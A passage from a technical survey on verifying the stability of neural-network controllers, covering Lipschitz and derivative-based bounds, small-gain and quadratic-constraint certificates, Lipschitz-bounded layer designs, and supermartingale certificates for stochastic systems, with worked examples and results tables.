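Local constants don't remove the loss described in the section on the margin, where the formula for L_Δv treats v at the next state and v at the current state as if they always changed in opposite directions. Avoiding that loss requires bounding their difference as a single function.

Take x⁺ = 0.9x and v = |x| again, on the cell from 0.45 to 0.55. At the centre v falls by 0.05, but the required margin is 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the cell fails. Interval arithmetic fails too, because it bounds the two values of v separately, and the next value can be as high as 0.495 while the current one can be as low as 0.45. If the program keeps both values as linear functions of x, it can subtract them before computing the bound and get 0.9x − x = −0.1x. This is at most −0.045 on the cell, so the cell passes.

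Programs such as *α,β-CROWN* propagate linear bounds of this kind through v, the policy and the dynamics together. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN to verify Lyapunov functions and policies. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) uses ReLU-type networks, which allow mixed-integer checks, and leaves out a small neighbourhood of the goal to avoid numerical problems. Wei and colleagues, who summarize both papers, point out that neither accounts for disturbances. In later work that Preciado cites, Davydov uses interval bounds to train the policy and the contraction metric to pass the check.

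### Using the slope at the centre

Wei and colleagues bound the decrease condition with derivatives. They work in continuous time, and their condition has the form Φ(x) ≥ 0, where Φ is how much faster v falls than a required rate, after subtracting the worst effect of a disturbance. Consider a cell with centre m and half-widths w₁, w₂ and so on, and let r be the distance from the centre to a corner. A Lipschitz constant K for Φ gives

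Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − K·r

throughout the cell. If Φ is smooth and H bounds the norm of its matrix of second derivatives, then

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − (|∂₁Φ(m)|·w₁ + |∂₂Φ(m)|·w₂ + …) − ½H·r².

The second bound uses the slope at the cell's centre instead of the steepest slope anywhere, and adds a correction for how much the slope can change within the cell. Halving the cell's size divides this correction by four but only halves the error K·r. A third bound uses the second derivatives at the centre and a limit on the third derivatives. Their program uses the tightest of the three bounds for each cell.

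For example, let Φ(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, so that K = 2 and H = 2. At x = 0.1, the first bound can cover a cell with a half-width of 0.005, and the second can cover one with a half-width of 0.041. In six dimensions, making cells eight times as wide would reduce their number by a factor of about 260,000. Most of this gain comes from using local information, because a local Lipschitz constant alone would allow a half-width of 0.037.

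Wei and colleagues also bound the number of cells in the worst case. To find the minimum of Φ to within δ on a box of volume V in n dimensions, the two bounds need on the order of

(√n·K·c/(2δ))ⁿ·V and (n·H·c²/(4δ))^(n/2)·V

cells, where c is the ratio of the box's longest side to its shortest, or 2 if that is larger. With n = 6, K = H = V = 1, c = 2 and δ = 0.001, the first number is about 2 × 10²⁰ and the second about 2 × 10¹¹. Both still grow exponentially with n, but the second has only half the exponent.

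Computing H and the limit on third derivatives requires bounds for the network v. Wei and colleagues build v from smooth layers with a prescribed Lipschitz constant and derive both bounds for these layers in closed form.

### Results on six systems

The table gives average times for a v with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Positivity means v is positive away from the goal. The last two columns give times for the decrease check with only the Lipschitz bound K·r and with dReal, the solver that Zhou and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues ran their program on a GPU, while dReal runs only on CPUs.

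| System | States | Positivity | Decrease | Decrease, Lipschitz bound only | Decrease, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.2 s | about 989 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 0.3 s | 1.9 s | not reported | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | not reported | about 107 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.4 s | 13 s | over 4 h | over 4 h |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 0.8 s | 506 s | not reported | over 6 h |
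| Robot arm | 8 | 9 s | 9.5 h | over 12 h | over 12 h |

The plain Lipschitz bound was faster for the pendulum because each cell takes less work and two dimensions need few cells. It ran out of time on systems with four or more dimensions. The dReal figures leave out two of the four pendulum trials and three of the four third-order system trials because they took more than an hour.

*α,β-CROWN* verified the pendulum's decrease condition in 4.4 seconds, but on the other five systems it returned invalid numbers or an error. These are software failures, so they don't show that its bounds are too loose. They did not occur when it checked positivity, which took 11 seconds for the robot arm.

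The certified regions were larger than those of the standard linear controller. For the pendulum, the region covered 72 percent of the state space, compared with 23 percent for the linear controller and 29 percent for an earlier neural method. For the pole on a cart, it covered 5.4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent.

In the higher dimensions, the decrease check took far longer than the positivity check, probably in part because the bound treats the policy separately. The policy is a clipped ReLU network and therefore has no second derivative. The bound combines the slopes of v and the dynamics before taking absolute values, so these can cancel, but it adds the policy's effect as a separate term, its Lipschitz constant times r. For example, ẋ = x + u with u = −2x gives the closed loop ẋ = −x, whose slope has absolute value 1, but bounding the two terms separately gives 1 + 2 = 3. The error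 from the policy term shrinks only in proportion to r, so the better of the two cell counts, which assumes a smooth Φ, does not apply to the decrease condition.

Using a local constant for the policy in each cell would reduce the error. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues use a policy constant of 38 in every cell, although the torque is limited to 15 in either direction. In cells where the torque stays at its limit, the policy's local constant is zero, so its part of the error could be dropped.

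The program reports success if every lower bound on Φ is at least zero, or if its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most 10⁻⁶. In the second case, Φ could be as low as −10⁻⁶. For the pole on a cart, v only has to fall at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the edge of the excluded ball, so it could still be rising there. To prove a strict decrease, a run has to meet the first condition or use a smaller tolerance.

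### The goal and the model

Like the grid check, all these methods leave a region around the goal unverified. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball around the goal, with a radius of 0.3 for the pendulum and 0.24 for the robot arm. Their certificate shows that the state enters a level set around this ball and stays there. If no disturbance persists at the goal, an engineer can verify the inside of the ball with the linear argument from the section on the margin.

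Direct bounds also require a formula for the dynamics. Wei and colleagues stress that their method does not certify an unknown system, only a model with a known limit on its error. For example, if the error is zero at the goal and has Lipschitz constants K_x in the state and K_u in the action, then at state x it is at most

(K_x + K_u·L_π)·‖x‖.

The policy's Lipschitz constant therefore reappears in the allowance for model error. With K_x = K_u = 0.01 and L_π = 38, the allowance is 0.39·‖x‖, and the policy accounts for 97 percent of it.

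For a contraction metric, even a small model error can use up most of the margin, because the certificate also depends on the error's derivatives. Preciado fitted a polynomial model to 300 noise-free samples of a known system. The model's error and the norm of the error's Jacobian were each at most 0.0005, but together they used up 95 percent of the certified margin. The certificate still carried over to the true system, but only because Preciado knew the true dynamics and could compute both bounds exactly.

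## Putting the network's slopes inside the Lyapunov inequality

Every certificate so far has needed a finite set of grid points or cells. If the plant (the system without its controller) is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, one matrix computation can prove the decrease condition at infinitely many states, even if the policy is a neural network. The proof uses only limits on the policy's slopes, the simplest of which is a Lipschitz constant.

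### The small-gain test

The gain G of a plant is the largest possible ratio of the size of its state sequence to the size of the action sequence that produced it, starting from the goal. The size of a sequence here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u has gain 2, since holding the action at 1 drives the state toward 2.

The small-gain test certifies the loop if G·L_π < 1. Let X be the size of the states over the first T steps and U the size of the actions. Then X ≤ G·U + c, where c accounts for the starting state. If π(0) = 0, the policy's Lipschitz constant gives U ≤ L_π·X, so

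X ≤ c / (1 − G·L_π).

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the sum of all squared states is finite and the state must converge to zero.

For the plant above, the test accepts every policy with L_π below 0.5. No test based on L_π alone could accept more, because u = 0.5x has constant 0.5 and gives x⁺ = x, so the state never moves toward the goal. The policy −tanh(x) at least halves the distance to the goal at every step, but it fails the test because its constant is 1, and a policy with that constant could also push the state away from the goal.

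### Unstable plants and the zero policy

The policy π(x) = 0 has Lipschitz constant 0, so it satisfies every Lipschitz bound. A stability proof that used only such a bound would also apply to this policy, so no such proof can exist for a plant that is unstable without control, however small the constant. The grid check avoids this problem because it also evaluates the policy at the grid points.

Suppose x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x) with π(0) = 0. If we know only that L_π = 1, then π(x) lies between −x and x, and the state can grow by a factor of up to 2.2 in one step. If we know that the slope of π lies between −1 and −0.4, the factor lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the state shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, which proves stability. The Lipschitz bound also allows a slope of −1, but it doesn't exclude a slope of zero, which would make the state grow by a factor of 1.2 at every step.

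The small-gain test can use this information if we first move part of the policy into the plant. We write π(x) = −0.7x + r(x), where the slope of the remainder r lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The new plant, 0.5x + r, has gain 2. Since 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 is below 1, the loop passes the test.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) uses the same step for unstable plants. It takes the linear part from the network's Jacobian at the goal or from linear bounds on the network's output over a region. The linear part has to stabilize the plant on its own, and the Lipschitz constant that then matters is the remainder's.

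### Replacing the constant by bounds on the action

Wang and colleagues then drop the Lipschitz constant. They consider a persistent disturbance, such as an attacker who falsifies a sensor reading by up to a fixed amount at every step. They use a network verifier to show that the actions stay within one limit as long as the measurements stay within another. They use the plant's equations to show that actions and disturbances of these sizes keep the measurements within their limit. Therefore, neither the actions nor the measurements can be the first to exceed their limit.

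They prove that this test succeeds whenever the Lipschitz-based one does, because multiplying the Lipschitz constant by the limit on the measurements gives a limit on the actions. A verifier can often prove a tighter limit.

For example, let x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w with a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.5, and let the policy be u = 0.6x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The policy's Lipschitz constant is 0.6 and the gain from u to x is 2, so the small-gain test fails because their product, 1.2, exceeds 1. But clipping keeps |u| ≤ 1, so if |x| ≤ 3, the next state has magnitude at most 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. A state that starts in this range therefore stays in it forever.

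The same example shows that this certificate does not guarantee stability. Near the goal, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.1x + w, so the goal is unstable, and without a disturbance the state settles at 2 or −2. Wang and colleagues say that their theorem proves boundedness, not stability, and argue that the difference matters little when a disturbance never stops.

They tested the new method on a pole balanced on a cart, using a linearized model and a ReLU policy with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The Lipschitz-based method could certify errors of up to 0.014 degrees in the measured pole angle. When the pole was allowed to lean by up to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large. The comparison favours the Lipschitz-based method, because its Lipschitz constant was estimated from samples and may be too small. The new method also worked when they rounded the policy's output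 to a few discrete levels, which makes the policy discontinuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

Simulation alone would have been misleading. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random disturbance moved the pole by at most 5.2 times 0.014 degrees, but a disturbance designed to excite the loop's resonance moved it by 31.4 times that amount.

### A range for each partial derivative

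A single Lipschitz constant does not distinguish between different measurements or actions. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, give each partial derivative of the policy its own range, so the certificate can account for whether an action increases or decreases with a measurement, or does not depend on it at all.

If action i has a derivative between a and b with respect to state j, then a change hⱼ in that state contributes some amount qᵢⱼ between a·hⱼ and b·hⱼ to the change in the action. This is the same kind of condition as the slope restriction on a neuron, and it takes the same quadratic form,

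(qᵢⱼ − a·hⱼ)(b·hⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

Jin and Lavaei add these inequalities, each scaled by its own nonnegative multiplier, to the rate of change of a quadratic function xᵀPx. They solve a semidefinite program for P and the multipliers together. The size of the resulting matrix grows with the number of states times the number of actions and does not depend on the number of neurons. The certificate stays valid while training changes the network's weights, as long as the derivatives remain in their ranges.

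It proves that the total energy of the states is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the random exploration added to the actions. The plant must already be stable. Jin and Lavaei meet this requirement with a simple linear controller and use the network to improve performance.

They applied the method to four aircraft flying in formation, a system with 15 states and 4 actions, and to frequency control in a 39-node model of the New England power grid. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant they could certify.

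| What the certificate uses | Flight formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| One Lipschitz constant | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the sign of most responses | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The second row follows from how the controllers are wired. The third has weaker support, because Jin and Lavaei took the signs from derivatives observed during training. In the power grid case, each controller's derivatives stayed almost entirely on one side of zero, so Jin and Lavaei allowed only a tenth of the full range on the other side. These ranges are estimated from samples, so the larger constants are certified only if someone also proves the ranges for the trained network, for example with the local gradient bounds from the previous section.

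The certificate also assumes that the system stays in a region where its nonlinear part is mild. For the power grid, this means assuming that the phase angles of connected generators differ by at most 60 degrees. The matrix inequality does not show that they stay within that limit.

Keeping the Lipschitz constant small reduced performance only slightly. On the power grid, a policy trained without a limit on the constant did slightly better at first. After about 500 rounds, its constant had grown so much that it lost its early improvement and began to destabilize the grid. The policy with a limit kept improving, and in a typical test its control cost was 23.9, compared with 50.8 for the linear controller.

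Jin and Lavaei also prove that their semidefinite program finds a certificate if the linear plant is stable for every set of separate responses qᵢⱼ within the ranges, including responses that depend on the past. Any conservatism in the test therefore comes from allowing combinations of responses that no single network could produce.

### The neurons inside the inequality

If the network's weights are known, the proof can use each neuron's slope restriction directly, without computing a Lipschitz constant for the policy. In a policy with one hidden layer and no offsets, the hidden neurons have inputs p = W₁x and outputs q, and the action is u = W₂q. The next state is x⁺ = Ax + BW₂q, so with v(x) = xᵀPx, v(x⁺) is a quadratic function of x and q.

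The slope restriction gives qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron, as in the section on semidefinite programming, except that the second input is now the goal, where all signals are zero. Suppose that for some weights tᵢ ≥ 0

(Ax + BW₂q)ᵀP(Ax + BW₂q) − xᵀPx + 2t₁q₁(p₁ − q₁) + 2t₂q₂(p₂ − q₂) + … < 0

for all x and q that are not both zero. By the same argument as for LipSDP, the change in v is then negative. The left-hand side is a quadratic function whose matrix has the block rows

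(AᵀPA − P, AᵀPBW₂ + W₁ᵀT) and (W₂ᵀBᵀPA + TW₁, W₂ᵀBᵀPBW₂ − 2T),

where T is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The condition holds exactly when all eigenvalues of this matrix are negative. Its entries are linear in P and T, so a semidefinite program can find the Lyapunov function and the weights in one computation. There is no grid and no margin, and the proof also covers the states next to the goal, which the grid check always leaves out.

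The policy −tanh(x), which failed the small-gain test on the plant 0.5x + u, is now easy to certify. With P = 1 and t = ½, the left-hand side is

(0.5x − q)² − x² + q(x − q) = −0.75x².

All other terms cancel, so v = x² falls by at least three quarters of its value at every step, from every starting state.

A slope restriction of 0 to 1 allows q = 0, which amounts to the zero policy. The inequality then requires AᵀPA − P to have only negative eigenvalues, which is possible only if the plant is stable without control. For an unstable plant, the certificate therefore needs a lower slope limit above zero for at least some neurons, and a tanh neuron has one only in a bounded region.

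For x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x), the ratio tanh(x)/x is at least 0.4 as long as |x| ≤ 2.4. The neuron's constraint becomes (q − 0.4x)(x − q) ≥ 0. With P = 1 and t = 1, the left-hand side is

(1.2x − q)² − x² + 2(q − 0.4x)(x − q) = −0.32x² − (q − 0.2x)²,

which is negative for every nonzero x. Since v falls, the state stays within 2.4, where the constraint holds, and converges. Widening the interval lowers the limit of 0.4. In this example the proof works until the limit reaches 0.2, at |x| ≈ 5, which is also where the true region of attraction ends. With more states and neurons, the certified region usually ends earlier.

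A ReLU neuron without an offset switches at the goal, so the lower limit on its slope is zero in every region around the goal. If an offset keeps the neuron active near the goal, its slope there is 1 and it causes no difficulty.

### Certified regions for a pendulum and a car

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, turned this local argument into a general method for networks with several layers. One first chooses an interval for the inputs of the first layer. Interval arithmetic then gives ranges for the later layers, and each range gives a lower and an upper limit for a neuron's ratio of output to input, measured from the goal. A second set of matrix conditions keeps the level set xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the region where the chosen intervals hold. For a row w of W₁ and an interval from −d to d, the condition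 is

wP⁻¹wᵀ ≤ d²,

because the square root of the left-hand side is the largest value of wx on the level set. Among all P that satisfy the conditions, the program picks the one with the smallest trace, which tends to make the level set large.

Yin and colleagues also allow nonlinear parts of the plant if these satisfy their own quadratic constraints. Such constraints, which control theorists call integral quadratic constraints, may involve sums over time. For a pendulum, the gravity term contains sin θ, which they write as θ minus the difference θ − sin θ. While the rod leans by at most 0.73 radians, about 42 degrees, this difference lies between 0 and 0.087·θ, and its slope lies between 0 and 0.255. The limit on the motor's torque is another function whose ratio of output to input has a known range.

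The pendulum policy has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning with all biases set to zero. The program found an ellipse of states from which the pendulum converges to upright. On this ellipse, each input p to the first layer's tanh functions stays within 0.1 of zero, where tanh(p)/p is at least 0.997. The first layer is therefore almost linear in the region the certificate covers.

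The second example is a car keeping its lane at 28 metres per second. It has four states: the distance from the lane's edge, the heading error, and their rates of change. Its policy is the same size as the pendulum's. The certificate allows for unknown steering dynamics that may add at most 10 percent of the commanded signal. Neither the pendulum nor the car returns to its goal without control, so a Lipschitz bound alone could not have certified either policy.

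For the car, Yin and colleagues also tried "off-by-one" constraints, which describe the neurons more precisely. The constraints so far compare each neuron's value with its value at the goal. An off-by-one constraint also compares its values at successive time steps, so it uses the slope between two arbitrary points.

| Constraints on the neurons | Trace of P | Determinant of P⁻¹ | Widest first-layer interval that works |
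|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the goal | 4.4 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | ±0.67 |
| Also comparison between time steps | 2.9 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | ±1.4 |

An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large rather than 3.4 times. The wider interval is the clearer gain. When the interval's limit is 0.67, a tanh neuron's ratio is at least 0.87, but when the limit is 1.4 the ratio can fall to 0.63, so the second program allows for much more curvature.

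The extra constraint requires one additional state per neuron to carry information from the previous step. With 64 neurons, P grows from 4 rows to at least 68, and from 10 independent entries to more than 2,300.

### Larger networks

Even without the additional states, the matrix has one row for every state and every neuron. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* splits the large inequality into one for the plant and one for the network. The two share a quadratic summary of the network, which for every pair of inputs requires

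hᵀY₁h + 2hᵀY₃g + gᵀY₂g ≤ 0,

where h is the difference between the inputs and g the difference between the outputs. With Y₁ = −I, Y₃ = 0 and Y₂ = I/L², this is a Lipschitz bound of L, and the plant's inequality becomes the small-gain test. The small-gain test is therefore a special case of the larger inequality, in which the summary keeps a single number.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows what the other entries can add. If the slope is between −1 and −0.4, then (g + h)(g + 0.4h) ≤ 0, which gives Y₁ = 0.4, Y₃ = 0.7 and Y₂ = 1. Y₃ encodes the sign of the policy's response, and a Lipschitz bound sets Y₃ to zero.

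To keep the computation small, the method runs a fast Lipschitz algorithm such as ECLipsE through all layers but the last and optimizes the rest together with P. For a network with 50 layers of 100 neurons and a plant that contributes 10 rows, the full matrix has 5,010 rows, compared with 210 for this reduced test and 110 for the small-gain test. The reduced test can miss certificates that the full test would find, because it fixes the weights of the earlier layers in advance. Repeating the optimization with updated weights recovers some of these certificates.

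Its constraints allow every neuron a slope of zero, so the plant must be stable without the network. In return, the certificate compares pairs of trajectories and can be used without knowing where the goal is, which helps when offsets shift the resting point. Without a further assumption, however, it shows only that trajectories approach each other, and they may not settle at a common point.

### Other activations, controllers and plants

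ReLU neurons have useful properties beyond the slope restriction (see the previous section). *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) uses such properties to build constraints over several time steps. In its numerical tests, these constraints certified larger stability margins than the standard constraints for slope-restricted functions, and sometimes much larger ones. The result covers a single ReLU, and the paper leaves the version for a whole layer to future work.

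*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) extends the inequality to networks whose neurons also feed back into their own inputs. It replaces −xᵀPx with −r²·xᵀPx for some r below 1, so v at each step is at most r² times its previous value, which gives the certificate a convergence rate. These controllers have a separate linear term, which can stabilize an unstable plant even if the neurons' slopes are allowed to be zero.

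Most of this work assumes a linear plant plus parts with known bounds. The bounds make the proof possible, but the proof must then cover every plant that satisfies them. For the pendulum, the inequality has to hold for every function within the limits for θ − sin θ and its slope, although only one of these functions describes the real pendulum. A learned model enters in the same way, as a linear part with an error of bounded size. Wang and colleagues fitted such a model of the cart and pole to 100 short simulated runs and certified nearly as much as with the true linear model. They got their error bound by refitting the model to resampled data. In their experience this bound held with high probability, but a guarantee would need one of the assumptions from the section on unknown dynamics.

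*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) goes further by allowing products of states and actions in the plant. It too describes the neurons by quadratic constraints, which make the result more conservative. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) certifies regions of attraction when the controller receives measurements at irregular times.

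The other restriction is the quadratic Lyapunov function, which can certify only ellipsoids. For plants whose states can never become negative, *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) uses a linear function of the state instead. This replaces the matrix inequality with ordinary linear inequalities, which take much less computation to solve, but the certified region is often even smaller.

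## Smaller constants by design, and what they change in practice

The methods so far bound the Lipschitz constants of a finished network. An engineer can also train the network to have small constants. They can't be made arbitrarily small, because a policy that stabilizes an unstable system has to respond strongly enough to changes in the state, and a certificate for a high success probability has to rise steeply towards the unsafe states.

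### Penalties during training

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, extended the grid check to systems with random disturbances and trained the certificate with such a penalty. It starts when L_v exceeds

δ / (τ·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)),

the value at which the margin of the grid check reaches a chosen number δ. With L_f = 1.1, L_π = 4, τ = 0.002 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 3.8. (The formula printed in the paper has its sign reversed and would penalize constants below the threshold.) Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, penalize both the policy and the certificate whenever the layer product in the 1-norm exceeds a threshold.

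A penalty doesn't guarantee small constants, because training may increase the penalty to improve the fit elsewhere, so the verifier has to compute the constants after training. The penalty's threshold is also hard to choose, since one that is too low can prevent training from converging. Badings and colleagues dropped the separate penalty on the certificate for this reason, but they still penalize the policy during its initial training if its layer product exceeds 10. Their loss also contains the margin, as the loss in the 2017 pendulum experiment did, so it favours small constants even without the certificate penalty.

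### Layers with a prescribed bound

One can also build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is at most a chosen γ for all parameter values. The usual design multiplies the input and the output by √γ and puts layers with constant 1 in between. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares four kinds of layer, all in the 2-norm.

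Spectral normalization divides a trainable matrix by its largest singular value. The largest singular value is then 1, but the others may be much smaller, so most directions shrink at every layer. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore usually well below γ.

An almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides each column i of a trainable matrix A by the square root of the sum of |(AᵀA)ᵢⱼ| over all j. This keeps the spectral norm of the rescaled matrix at or below 1, and in practice its singular values tend to be near 1.

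An orthogonal layer has a weight matrix W whose singular values are all exactly 1. The layer computes W from a trainable square matrix P by forming A = P − Pᵀ and applying the Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. For example, if A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W is then a rotation by about 53 degrees, which preserves the length of every vector.

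These three designs still multiply layer norms and make no use of the slope restriction. The sandwich layer does. It computes

√2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and the matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. To see that its constant is at most 1, let h be the change in the input, q the change in the output of σ, and r = Ψq. The slope restriction, weighted by the squares of Ψ's entries, gives ‖r‖² ≤ √2·rᵀBh. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared change in the layer's output is

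2‖r‖² − 2‖Bᵀr‖² ≤ 2√2·rᵀBh − 2‖Bᵀr‖² = ‖h‖² − ‖h − √2·Bᵀr‖²,

which is at most ‖h‖².

The squares of Ψ's entries play the same role as LipSDP's neuron weights, except that they are trained along with the network's other parameters. For example, the three-neuron network from the section on semidefinite programming has a LipSDP bound of 1.06 and a product of spectral norms of 2.12. If we divide its output by 1.06, a sandwich layer followed by a linear layer can represent the scaled network exactly with a prescribed bound of 1. With spectral normalization and the same bound, we would have to divide the output by 2.12 instead, which makes it half as large.

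Wei and colleagues use layers of this kind for both the Lyapunov function and the policy. They subtract the Lyapunov network's output at the goal so that v is zero there, which does not increase the Lipschitz constant. They accept that a prescribed bound reduces what a network can express, but note that a Lyapunov function on a bounded domain can always be rescaled to fit the bound. Rescaling does not make the grid check easier to pass, as the section on the margin showed. A policy can't be rescaled without changing how the system behaves, so a prescribed bound is a real restriction on the policy, and Wei and colleagues suggest allowing it a larger bound.

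### Pendulum and Pong

Barbara and colleagues measured how well policies with built-in Lipschitz bounds withstand disturbances. They also showed how much performance these policies lose when the bound is small, but they did not certify any closed loop.

On the pendulum, they compared sandwich policies with an unconstrained network of similar size. The best policy for swinging the rod up switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and the other. With γ = 4, the switch became smoother and the average reward fell only slightly, from −153 to −157. When measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds, the sandwich policy could still hold the rod upright, but the unconstrained policy could not. The same happened under small measurement errors designed to do the most damage. Lowering γ to 3 made the policy worse.

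The four kinds of layer were compared only on Pong, a video game in which the policy sees images and the score ranges from −21 to 21. The table gives averages over four training runs. The steepest slope comes from a numerical search, so it is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The last column gives the 2-norm of the smallest image perturbation that made the policy lose.

| Layers | Prescribed bound γ | Steepest slope found | Score | Perturbation needed to beat it |
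|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | lost without one |
| Almost orthogonal | 10 | 3.0 | −16.9 | lost without one |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Almost orthogonal | 100 | 17 | 8.9 | 42.3 |
| Orthogonal | 100 | 47 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
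| Sandwich | 100 | 43 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

At γ = 10, the spectrally normalized networks reached less than a third of the allowed slope and lost nearly every point. The orthogonal networks came closest to their bound, but the sandwich networks played better and were harder to beat. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the larger set of functions that sandwich layers can represent. All the runs used training settings chosen for the unconstrained network. The spectrally normalized networks learned very slowly with these settings, which may account for some of their deficit.

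A certificate depends on γ because γ is the proven bound. Spectral normalization reached a score of 14.8 at γ = 100, while sandwich layers reached 17.5 at γ = 5. Using these γ values as L_π in the grid example, with L_v = 2 and L_f = 1.1, would give combined constants of 224 and 15. Running LipSDP on the trained network could narrow the gap, but it cannot recover good policies that the layers were unable to represent.

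### How flat a stabilizing policy can be

Take the system x⁺ = ax + bu with |a| > 1, which is unstable without control, and a policy with π(0) = 0. The action has magnitude at most L_π|x|, so

|x⁺| ≥ (|a| − |b|·L_π)·|x|.

If L_π ≤ (|a| − 1)/|b|, the factor in brackets is at least 1 and the state never gets closer to the goal. A stabilizing policy therefore needs a Lipschitz constant above this bound. The bound is 0.2 for x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and 2 if the actuator is a tenth as strong (b = 0.1).

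Faster sampling does not lower the floor. Suppose the system follows ẋ = λx + βu with λ and β positive, and the controller holds each action for a time h. Then a = e^{λh} and b = β(e^{λh} − 1)/λ, so the floor is λ/β for every h.

The floor also limits how much a tighter bound on the policy can help the grid check. Even with separate constants for state and action, the closed-loop bound is |a| + |b|·L_π, which exceeds 2|a| − 1 for every stabilizing policy. The combined constant therefore exceeds 2|a|·L_v, however tight the policy bound is.

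In practice, a trained policy's Lipschitz bound may be far above the floor. In the pendulum that Badings and colleagues use, gravity contributes 15·sin θ to the angular acceleration and the action u contributes 160u. To hold the rod upright, the policy has to respond to a lean with a slope of more than 15/160, or about 0.09. Their trained policies had an average bound of 0.70 for a target probability of 0.8. They use Lipschitz constants for the dynamics of 1.79 in the state and 8.4 in the action, so the closed-loop bound is 1.79 + 8.4 × 0.70 ≈ 7.7, compared with 2.6 at the floor.

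### Certificates for random systems

The lower limit on the certificate's own Lipschitz constant arises in systems with random disturbances, x⁺ = f(x, π(x), ω), where ω is noise with a known distribution. If the noise can push the state away from the goal, no function of the state is guaranteed to decrease at every step. Lechner and colleagues therefore use a ranking supermartingale, a nonnegative function v whose expected value decreases by at least some ε > 0 in every step taken from outside a target set. The system then reaches the target with probability 1, in at most v(x₀)/ε steps on average from the initial state x₀. For example, if v(x₀) = 3 and ε = 0.01, the average is at most 300 steps.

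The target is a small region around the goal, so v does not have to decrease near the goal, where the ordinary grid check always fails. A proof of stability then has to assume that the system cannot leave the target set once it is inside. In the experiments on a linear system and a pendulum, the target set was ‖x‖₁ ≤ 0.2 and the state space was ‖x‖₁ ≤ 0.5. The grids had covering radii of 0.002 and 0.01.

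The grid check is almost the same with noise. At each grid point outside the target, the expected value of v at the next state must be below v(x) − K·τ, where K is the combined constant from the original check. The Lipschitz argument holds for each value of the noise, so it also holds for the average. No formula gives the expected output of a neural network, and sampling the noise would give only a statistical estimate, so the program divides the range of the noise into cells, bounds v from above in each cell with interval arithmetic, and weights the bounds by the cells' probabilities.

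A system with a ranking supermartingale can still pass through an unsafe state on its way to the target. Žikelić and colleagues introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale to address this. To prove a success probability of at least ρ, v must be at most 1 at all initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at all unsafe states. It has to decrease in expectation only at states outside the target where v is at most 1/(1 − ρ).

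For ρ = 0.9, the system can become unsafe only if v rises from at most 1 to at least 10. Because v falls on average, its average can't exceed its starting value. Since v is also never negative, a probability above 0.1 of reaching 10 would make that average exceed 1. So v stays below 10 with probability at least 0.9, and the steady expected decrease then takes the system to the target.

In the method's original test, Žikelić and colleagues trained policies and certificates with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Within a three-hour limit, they proved success probabilities of 93.3 percent for a linear system, 92.1 percent for a pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task. When they instead trained a plain ranking supermartingale and then extracted a safety probability from it, they got 83.4 percent for the linear system, 47.9 percent for the pendulum and no result for collision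 avoidance.

### The floor on the certificate's constant

Since v is at most 1 at the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones, it has to climb by the difference over the distance between the two sets. Badings and colleagues conclude that

L_v ≥ (1/(1 − ρ) − 1) / (distance between the initial and unsafe sets),

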